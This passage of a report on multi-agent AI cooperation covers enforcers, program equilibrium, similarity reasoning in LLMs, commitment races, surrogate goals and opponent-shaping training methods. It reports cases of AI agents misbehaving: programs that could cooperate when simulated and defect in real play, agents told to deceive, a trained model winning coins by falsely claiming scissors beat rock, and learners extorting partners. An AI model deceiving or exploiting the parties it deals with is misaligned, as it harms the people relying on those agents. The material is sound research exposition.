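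An AI agent has no legal standing, so a company or person must be liable for whatever the deposit doesn't cover. This liability changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent takes it into account when making decisions. Agents in the learning experiments do this automatically because transfers are part of their reward. An AI travel agent instructed only to fetch fares quickly may ignore a penalty charged to its owner, who would then have to change the instructions.

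A mediator needs less of this because it collects no money and doesn't have to catch violators. But it must control the agents' access to the database, because an agent that delegates and still sends its own requests would defeat the scheme. The agents also need to know the mediator's plan before they choose whether to delegate. Tewolde suggests that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each such system, listing its required infrastructure, guarantees, test results and known failures.

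### Who enforces the enforcer

One objection to contracts and mediators is that two agents that can find a trustworthy third party, agree on its powers and rely on its honesty seem to have done most of the cooperating already. An enforcer with its own interests is also another player, and it might take bribes.

An enforcer has a reason to stay honest because it meets the same agents, or others like them, repeatedly, even if any two of them meet only once. Suppose it charges each agent 0.1 per encounter, which both can easily afford because each gains 1 from the contract. A defector who owes 1.5 would offer a bribe of at most 1.5 to escape payment. If the enforcer would lose all its later business by taking the bribe, and the chance of another encounter is 0.9 each time, it would give up an expected nine encounters and 1.8 in fees, which is more than the bribe. The incentive to refuse is far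 stronger for a marketplace that expects thousands of transactions. The contract therefore lets two strangers rely on an enforcer with this incentive instead of on each other.

The reply fails if bribes go unnoticed, or if the agents have no other enforcer to turn to. It also doesn't help where nobody has power over both parties. Repeated interaction has an advantage in those cases because it needs no enforcer. A dishonest mediator can be easier to catch if it is software, because the operator can publish its program for the agents to inspect before they delegate. But agents that can read a mediator's program might also be able to read each other's, in which case they may not need the mediator.

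## Agents that condition on each other's programs or similarity

Suppose the two travel companies submit their agents' programs to the database operator, which shows each program the other's text before running both. A program can then contain the instruction "cooperate if the other program will", which the computer will carry out. Nobody has to detect flooding or collect payments afterwards, though the companies must trust the operator to run the programs they submitted. Game theorists call a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither owner could gain by changing only its own program.

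### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both companies submit this program, both agents cooperate and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, even if the agents meet only once.

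Tennenholtz also proved a counterpart to the folk theorem for repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that players could get by choosing their actions independently, including at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. As in repeated games, these payoffs can be very unequal, and two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

The rule is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. If B's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, B's program still works the same way, but the texts no longer match and both agents defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a population of such programs would split into cliques, each cooperating only with its own members. A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but its programmer would have to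 know them all in advance.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

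The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements about numbers and programs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. In this case, S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

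1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Both therefore cooperate, which makes S true.
4. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out and prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove that L has a proof, so it can combine this with L to prove S. By assumption, S is true if S has a proof. The system has therefore shown that if L has a proof, S is true. This is L itself, so L has a proof, and S follows.

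FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages, because the argument depends on what the programs do. But a real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended Löb's theorem to programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Löb's argument lets them do so without an endless proof that A proves that B proves that A cooperates, and so on.

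FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns its owner 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. Exploiting them is better for its owner but lowers the total payoff from 4 to 3.

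Small changes to these programs can have surprising effects, as Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other if their search limit is high enough, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot. This happens because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs also swaps the actions they take, a symmetry that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved for their formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). The symmetry also settled a case that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open, in which the friendlier program meets a FairBot with the same search limit. The two must take opposite actions, and since FairBot cannot be exploited, it gets 3 and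 the other gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with proof-verification software, because such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand.

### Simulating the other program

A program could avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end and neither program reaches a decision. To solve this, *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

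When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations by cooperating. Every earlier run in the chain copies that cooperation, so both agents cooperate. With ε = 0.1, a chain contains ten runs on average.

To see whether B could do better by exploiting this program, suppose B's program cooperates against it with probability *c*. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. With the standing payoffs, B's average is 1 plus twice the probability that A cooperates, minus the probability that B does:

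1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with *c*, so B does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If it always defected, it would get 1 + 2ε, or 1.2 at ε = 0.1. B gets 2 whatever it does if ε is 1/2, and gains by defecting only if ε is higher.

This is the same threshold as for repeated dealings, where cooperation required a continuation probability δ of at least 1/2. The simulated run corresponds to the previous round, and 1 − ε corresponds to δ. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between games among such programs and repeated games.

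The table shows what each program earns on average against four others, with ε = 0.1.

| | Its exact copy | A copy with one changed comment | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz's program** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Oesterheld's program is the only one of the four that a defector can exploit, although it loses only ε on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer. The method is harder to use in larger groups. With three players, each run may simulate two others, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one and the simulations can multiply without end. The method also fails if a program can detect that it is being simulated, since it could cooperate in the simulation and defect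 in the real encounter.

### When agents see only part of the program

The behaviour of an agent built on a large language model depends on billions of numerical parameters, and nobody knows how to prove what such an agent will do. Companies are also unlikely to share these parameters with a competitor, so another agent might learn only which model it is dealing with, or how that model answers some test questions.

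Duclaux and colleagues worked out when such partial information is useless. If each owner can always substitute a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the other agent, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Test questions therefore help only if an agent cannot distinguish them from real encounters. In the team's prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency let the programs sustain more cooperation.

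Language models could make themselves easier to understand by writing short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models predicted whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

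Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other during play, which they did most in the first match. After that, the agents moved towards simple programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to the other program's moves and don't need to read its code. Agents instructed to deceive did not score much better than their opponents, but in an evolutionary simulation based on these payoffs, a population of deceivers was as stable as a population of cooperators. The agents could clearly understand and respond to one another's code, but because every match lasted ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation. The experiment doesn't show what the agents would do in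 a one-round game.

### Similarity as evidence

Two agents that know they think alike may be able to cooperate without reading each other's programs. Many companies use the same few language models, so an agent may often meet one that reasons almost exactly as it does. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability *p*, and A treats its own choice as evidence of B's. If A cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2*p*. If A defects, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better if *p* exceeds 3/4.

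The threshold depends on what "similar" means. Suppose instead that B's decision mirrors A's with probability *s* and is otherwise independent of it. Cooperating is then better if *s* exceeds 1/2, whatever B does when it decides independently. If B tosses a coin in those cases, the two thresholds are equivalent, because the choices match three-quarters of the time when *s* is 1/2.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and A's choice has no effect on B's. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting. A's cooperation may be evidence that B will cooperate, but on this view that gives A no reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists reply that if nearly all agents like A who cooperate get 2 and nearly all who defect get 1, A should expect the same. The dispute does not arise for program equilibrium, because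 B's program reads A's, so A's choice of program affects what B does.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle such information. They gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma with the standing payoffs and told them to maximise their own points. They then told the models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often giving the causal argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and less often above that.

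The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. Their cooperation therefore looks like a calculation based on similarity, and gives little evidence of a cooperative disposition. It also depended on wording. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, and another model, Gemma, cooperated only at 0 per cent difference.

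A more serious problem is that some models responded to meaningless scores. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent, and GPT defected as before. An agent could exploit models such as Gemini and Claude by inventing a high score and then defecting.

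Results with genuine scores depended on how similarity was measured. When Kundu and colleagues used the models' answers to moral questions, the pairs averaged 1.73, nearly three-quarters of the possible gain over mutual defection. When the researchers used answers to a very difficult academic exam, the models agreed so rarely that they almost always defected and averaged 1.02. The average rose to 1.62 when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged their own similarity. They tended to rate themselves as similar even to models whose answers differed greatly from their own. Because the experiments used only ten samples per decision and mostly small, inexpensive models, the exact rates are less informative than the large differences between models.

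### Threats and commitment races

Agents can also use commitments to threaten each other. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, the advertisements would only cost Alice money, so he might reasonably doubt that she would buy them. But if Bob can read Alice's program and see that it will buy them automatically, the threat becomes believable.

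Commitment also gives an advantage to whoever commits first. Suppose travel company A publishes a program that, if B's program always cooperates, defects with probability 1/3 and otherwise cooperates. Against any other program, it always defects. B can get 4/3 on average by always cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else, so it always cooperates, and A averages 7/3. If B had published this program first, B would have got the higher payoff.

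Each company therefore has a reason to commit before reading the other's program, and perhaps before thinking carefully about its own, which creates a *commitment race*. If both publish the demanding program at once, neither meets the other's condition, so both defect and get 1. B could protect itself by committing in advance to reject any offer below 2, but this works only if A learns of it before committing, so speed still matters. Two companies with different ideas of a fair division could also reject each other's offers and get 1 each. The race depends on commitments being visible and irreversible, since committing first gives no advantage if everyone knows the program can still change.

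### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Refusing all threats is one defence, but Bob is harmed if Alice doesn't believe the refusal and carries out her threat. A *surrogate goal* makes a failed threat less harmful. Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on negative advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

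Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost sales, and his agent refuses three threats in ten. The original threat then costs him an average of $150 in lost sales each time it is made. Replacing it with the surrogate threat removes that loss and leaves Alice's position unchanged. Bob's agent still gives in to seven threats in ten, so the surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion.

For the surrogate goal to work, Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this risks more damage if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

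They tested whether language models can adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing the models worked poorly. A better method used three prompts: one to detect a surrogate threat, one to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and one to respond to the rewritten version. The model making the final decision was never told that the threat was harmless. Knowing this might have made it more willing to refuse. Further training on example responses worked about as well, but it did more than the prompts to change how the models behaved when money might burn for unrelated reasons, such as in a fire. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The experiment also covered only the target's side, so it doesn't show that a threatener would switch to burning money.

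Surrogate goals are an example of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as under the original instructions, whatever those were. Alice and Bob don't have to estimate how often threats would succeed, because neither is worse off in any case.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to agents that read each other's programs. The programs first work out what they would have done and, if the result is wasteful, "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. In the commitment race, the two companies could add a clause under which both agents cooperate if their demands would otherwise lead both to defect. Each company would then get 2 instead of 1 from a clash. However, this improvement is guaranteed only if the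 initial demands stay the same, and a company may demand more if it knows it will lose less in a clash. A company that makes the demanding offer now gets 7/3 if the other gives in and 2 if they clash, so it has little reason to offer an equal split.

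## How learning agents come to defect or cooperate

Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments wrote their strategies by hand, but developers of AI agents rarely do. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a program adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. When two agents each learn this way from only their own reward, they usually learn to defect, even in repeated games where cooperation would be an equilibrium.

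### Why each learning step reduces cooperation

Suppose the two travel agents share the database once. A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. Averaged over the four cells of the payoff table, A earns

1 + 2*q* − *p*.

Suppose two agents, A and B, play a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Most learning methods approximate *gradient ascent*, which changes each parameter in whichever direction raises the agent's payoff. The gradient for *p*, A's probability of cooperating, is −1 whatever B does, so A always learns to cooperate less, and B does too. If both start at 0.5, each earns 1.5. If both then drop to 0.4, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so each earns 1.4. This continues until both always defect and earn 1. A large enough fine for defecting would make the gradient positive, and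 the same learning process would then lead to full cooperation.

Repetition helps less than one might expect. Suppose A cooperates with probability *b* after B defects and *b* + *r* after B cooperates, so *r* measures how strongly A rewards cooperation. Tit for tat has *b* = 0 and *r* = 1. For simplicity, let B cooperate with a constant probability *q*. Over a long game, A then cooperates in a fraction *b* + *rq* of rounds, and the average payoffs are

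A: 1 + 2*q* − (*b* + *rq*)

B: 1 + 2(*b* + *rq*) − *q*.

B's gradient is 2*r* − 1, so B learns to cooperate only if *r* is above 1/2. If A starts with two random probabilities, *r* has a one in eight chance of starting above 1/2. A's gradient for *r* is −*q*, so A then learns to lower *r* and stop rewarding B's cooperation, although that reward is the only thing that could make B cooperate.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of *naive learners*, which treat the other agent as a fixed part of their surroundings, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used this report's usual payoffs with 3 subtracted from each. With the 3 added back, the agents averaged 1.02 a round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection.

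### Dilemmas that take many steps

Defecting is a single choice in a payoff table, but in practice an agent also has to learn how to defect or cooperate, which can take many actions. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this with two simple video games. A *sequential social dilemma* is a game of many steps in which patterns of behaviour, rather than single moves, have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

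In Gathering, two players earn 1 point for each apple they pick, and apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for the hits but has the apples to itself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often the agents fired. The agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When there were more apples than one agent could pick, removing the rival brought no gain, and the agents did not learn to do it. Scarcity in Gathering affected the agents' rewards, whereas some tests only describe scarcity to a language model.

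In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when this distance was larger or when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to larger networks helping most with the harder skill. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table would not show this difference, because both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, even though a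 longer future supports cooperation among reciprocators. In Gathering, this is probably because firing brings a benefit only later, when the rival is gone.

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may still fail with others. Melting Pot, a later collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, tests for this by placing trained agents among agents they did not meet in training. In some tests the trained agents make up most of the group, and in others they are a minority among agents with established habits. The score is the average reward of the trained agents alone.

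### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues proposed that an agent should take account of how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns, an approach now known as *opponent shaping*. Their method, LOLA, maximises A's payoff as it will be after B's next learning step, which it assumes will be a naive one. Write θ for an agent's parameters and V for its expected payoff. LOLA changes A's parameters in proportion to

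∂V<sub>A</sub>/∂θ<sub>A</sub> + η · (∂V<sub>A</sub>/∂θ<sub>B</sub>) · (∂²V<sub>B</sub>/∂θ<sub>A</sub>∂θ<sub>B</sub>).

The first term is the naive gradient. The second is the product of three factors: η, the assumed size of B's learning step; how much A gains when B's parameters change; and how much a change in A's parameters changes B's gradient. If the database game is played only once, this last factor is zero, because B's gradient is −1 whatever A does, so two LOLA agents would still learn to defect.

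In the repeated game, B's gradient is 2*r* − 1, so each unit of *r* raises it by 2. A gains 2 − *r* from each unit of *q*. LOLA therefore moves *r* in the direction

−*q* + 2η(2 − *r*).

At *r* = 0 and *q* = 0.5, this is positive if η is above 1/8, so A starts to reward B's cooperation. Cooperating after B defects has no such benefit because *b* does not affect B's gradient, so A learns to stop doing it. A therefore moves towards tit for tat purely to raise its own payoff, and once *r* passes 1/2, B learns to cooperate.

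A must be able to influence B's learning step as well as predict it. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, LOLA treats B's step as a function of A's parameters. An agent that only predicted B's next policy and chose the best reply to it would have no reason to start rewarding cooperation.

When both agents used LOLA, Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit for tat at 81 per cent, against 20.8 per cent for naive learners. The LOLA agents' average payoff was 1.94 on the standing scale. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, the figures fell to 66.4 per cent and 1.83. A separate comparison paired the two learning rules with each other, and the table gives A's payoff and then B's on the same scale.

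| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns naively** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **A uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A does better with LOLA whichever rule B uses. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate learner that assumes its partner uses LOLA. It scored 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 that plain LOLA scored, so they found no sign of an arms race towards deeper look-ahead. However, they tested only gradient-based learners, and expected that other methods might exploit LOLA.

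They also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Where LOLA fails

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, which a competing company is unlikely to share. An agent can estimate them from the other's behaviour, but in the Coin Game this reduced the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour to about 60 per cent.

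LOLA also assumes that the other agent learns naively, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Each then expects the other to adapt but doesn't account for being shaped itself, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. As a result, LOLA can push two agents away from a stable outcome where naive learners would have stayed. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that LOLA leaves out of its gradient and, according to *LOQA* (2024), blends LOLA with a more stable method. *COLA* tries to remove the false assumption about how the other agent learns.

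A third problem is that LOLA is not designed to favour fair outcomes. An agent using it changes the other agent's learning to benefit itself, which may mean exploiting a naive learner.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained shapers by trial and error instead. A shaper plays a series of games against a naive learner, which updates its parameters after each game. The shaper updates only at the end of the series, so the reward it learns from includes the effect of its early moves on what the naive learner learned. This method requires neither the learner's parameters nor second derivatives.

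Naive learners usually update on a large batch of games, so any single move by the shaper has very little effect. Meulemans and colleagues corrected for this by adding up the small effects across the batch. When they trained the same kind of network using an earlier method without this correction, the whole group ended up defecting.

The new shapers learned to extort naive learners. The extortioner described earlier shows why this works. Its *r* is 0.8, which gives its partner a gradient of 0.6, so the partner learns to cooperate even though the extortioner keeps most of the gain.

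If two extortioners meet and both keep learning, each finds that the other rewards cooperation, so both learn to cooperate more, but they have to learn extortion first. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, shapers reached cooperation only in groups that also included naive learners. Groups of shapers alone could not escape mutual defection, because no shaper could see its moves change what a partner learned.

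Meulemans and colleagues think this also explains LOLA's success. With a short look-ahead, LOLA models a partner that has learned only a little and is still much like the real one, which is also a shaper. With a long look-ahead, the modelled partner becomes a fully naive learner worth extorting. In their tests, LOLA agents with short look-aheads cooperated, while those with long ones tried to extort each other and received little reward.

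Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in a simplified, two-player version of Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games. Players earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river earns no direct reward. Players can also "zap" each other, which temporarily freezes the victim. Two shapers zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the earlier methods. A naive learner paired with a shaper did more than its share of the cleaning, but still earned more than it did with agents trained by the earlier methods.

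### Training with varied partners

Separate groups of naive learners and shapers may not be necessary. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used agents capable of *in-context learning*, which means they adapt within a game by responding to its history, without changing their parameters. Large language models do this too. Such an agent can be shaped within a game, like a naive learner, while training between games teaches it to shape others.

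The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Half of their games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple program whose probability of cooperating was set at random, separately for the first round and for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under each of two training algorithms.

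The agents defected against each other instead when Weis and colleagues either removed the random programs or told the agents at the start whom they were facing, so they didn't have to work it out during the game. Both results support the researchers' explanation that the agents have to become adaptable, and so open to extortion, before they can push each other towards cooperation.

They then tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against random programs quickly found the best reply to each new one. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation, although with one of the two algorithms some pairs later returned to defection.

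Weis and colleagues suggest that the method could scale to language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. They have not shown this, since their agents were small recurrent networks that played only the prisoner's dilemma. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which the researchers considered a good enough substitute for an endless game because the networks were so small. A more capable agent might learn to reason backwards from the last round and defect throughout.

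### Language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that the habits language models learn from human writing did not protect them from the drift to defection. They trained several small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to maximise their own reward in three two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers called the actions A and B to keep the models from simply recognising the game. Every model's payoff began above that of mutual defection and fell to it.

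In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. Honest agents that give every coin to the winner average 50 each per round, because each wins half the time. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins per round and averages 27.5. After ordinary training, the models honestly told each other their hands but still demanded all the coins.

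LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a newer method, Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage for A more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies B's advantage from A's current action by the sum of A's recent advantages. The table shows how this term affects A's action.

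| A's recent results | Action helps B | Action harms B |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than average** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Worse than average** | Less likely | More likely |

A therefore learns to help B after rounds that went well for A and to harm B after rounds that went badly. If A's good results came from B's cooperation, B then learns that cooperating increases its own reward. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, so either one developer must train them together or their separate developers must share data. Once trained, the agent has only the information an ordinary player would have.

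In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation was worth 3 a round, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 a round with each other. Agents trained without the extra term averaged 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The next table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of agent based on Qwen 2.5. The second kind learned from the two agents' total reward, which is one of several ways to train cooperative preferences directly.

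| Agent's training | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Own reward only (greedy)** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Both agents' total reward** | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained on the total reward did best together, but a greedy partner earned 50.6 a round at their expense. Against Advantage Alignment, a greedy partner earned only 30. Advantage Alignment was not entirely fair, though, since its agents earned 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, which earned 37.1. It was also unreliable, as its agents became greedy in two of the eight training runs, which lowered the 41.6 average. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, its output became garbled in all three runs.

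These experiments are less like small games than the earlier ones, because the agents had to negotiate in words and deal with private information. But they still involved only two players at a time and models far smaller than the leading ones.

Shaping also works between language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave a small Gemma model a running count of past outcomes instead of its partner's parameters. The partner updated after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games. The same technique let the shaper steer partners into outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and into better joint outcomes in the stag hunt.

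An agent can be exploited even if its parameters never change. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, a claim the larger model accepted. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano in a single run. When a new learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it found no way to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate.

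## Training cooperative preferences and norms into agents

An agent that learned through opponent shaping cooperates because this raises its own reward, and it may exploit a partner that lets it. A developer can instead train the agent to prefer cooperation itself, so that it cooperates even with a stranger it will never meet again. This requires no agreement with other developers and no outside enforcer, but partners that don't share the preference can exploit the agent at its owner's expense.

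### Giving weight to the other party's payoff

In the simplest cooperative preference, introduced earlier, A adds B's payoff times a weight *w* to its own, and prefers to cooperate once *w* exceeds 1/2. The table shows how A values each outcome of the database game, first for any *w* and then for *w* = 0.75.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 + 2*w* = 3.5 | 3*w* = 2.25 |
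| **A defects** | 3 | 1 + *w* = 1.75 |

Whatever B does, cooperating changes A's valuation by 2*w* − 1, which is also A's gradient during training. At *w* = 0.75 the gradient is +0.5, so A learns to cooperate fully, whereas a selfish learner would learn to defect.

A selfish B still earns 3 against such an agent, while A earns 0. Further training won't correct this, because A values that outcome at 2.25 and mutual defection at only 1.75. The travel company that owns A bears the loss because its fare searches are slow. A negative weight makes an agent competitive. At *w* = −1, A cares only about its lead over B, and if B has the same preference, they are playing a zero-sum game.

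### Guilt and envy

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different preference, *inequity aversion*, to explain why people in experiments often give up money for a fairer result. A player *i* with payoff *r*<sub>i</sub> in a group of *N* has the utility

*r*<sub>i</sub> − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>j</sub>, 0),

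where the sums run over the other players *j*. The number α measures how much the player minds earning less than others, and β how much it minds earning more. Roughly, α stands for envy and β for guilt. With two players and the standing payoffs, A's utility is as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | −3α |
| **A defects** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

If B cooperates, A prefers to cooperate once β exceeds 1/3. If B defects, A always prefers to defect. When both agents have β > 1/3, their guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each cooperates only if it expects the other to. With β = 0.5 and no envy, A cooperates only if it believes the chance that B will cooperate is above 2/3. Envy of α = 0.5 raises that threshold to 5/6, because a lone cooperator now suffers from falling behind as well as earning nothing. Unlike an agent with a high *w*,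 an agent with these preferences stops cooperating with a partner it knows to be selfish.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built these preferences into learning agents. They chose not to train on the group's total reward, partly because each agent then gets credit for the others' work, a problem that worsens as the group grows. In groups of five, their agents played a version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up and a game called Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games a player could fine another, which reduced the player's own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Because rewards arrived at different times, each agent compared running totals of the players' rewards that gave recent rewards more weight.

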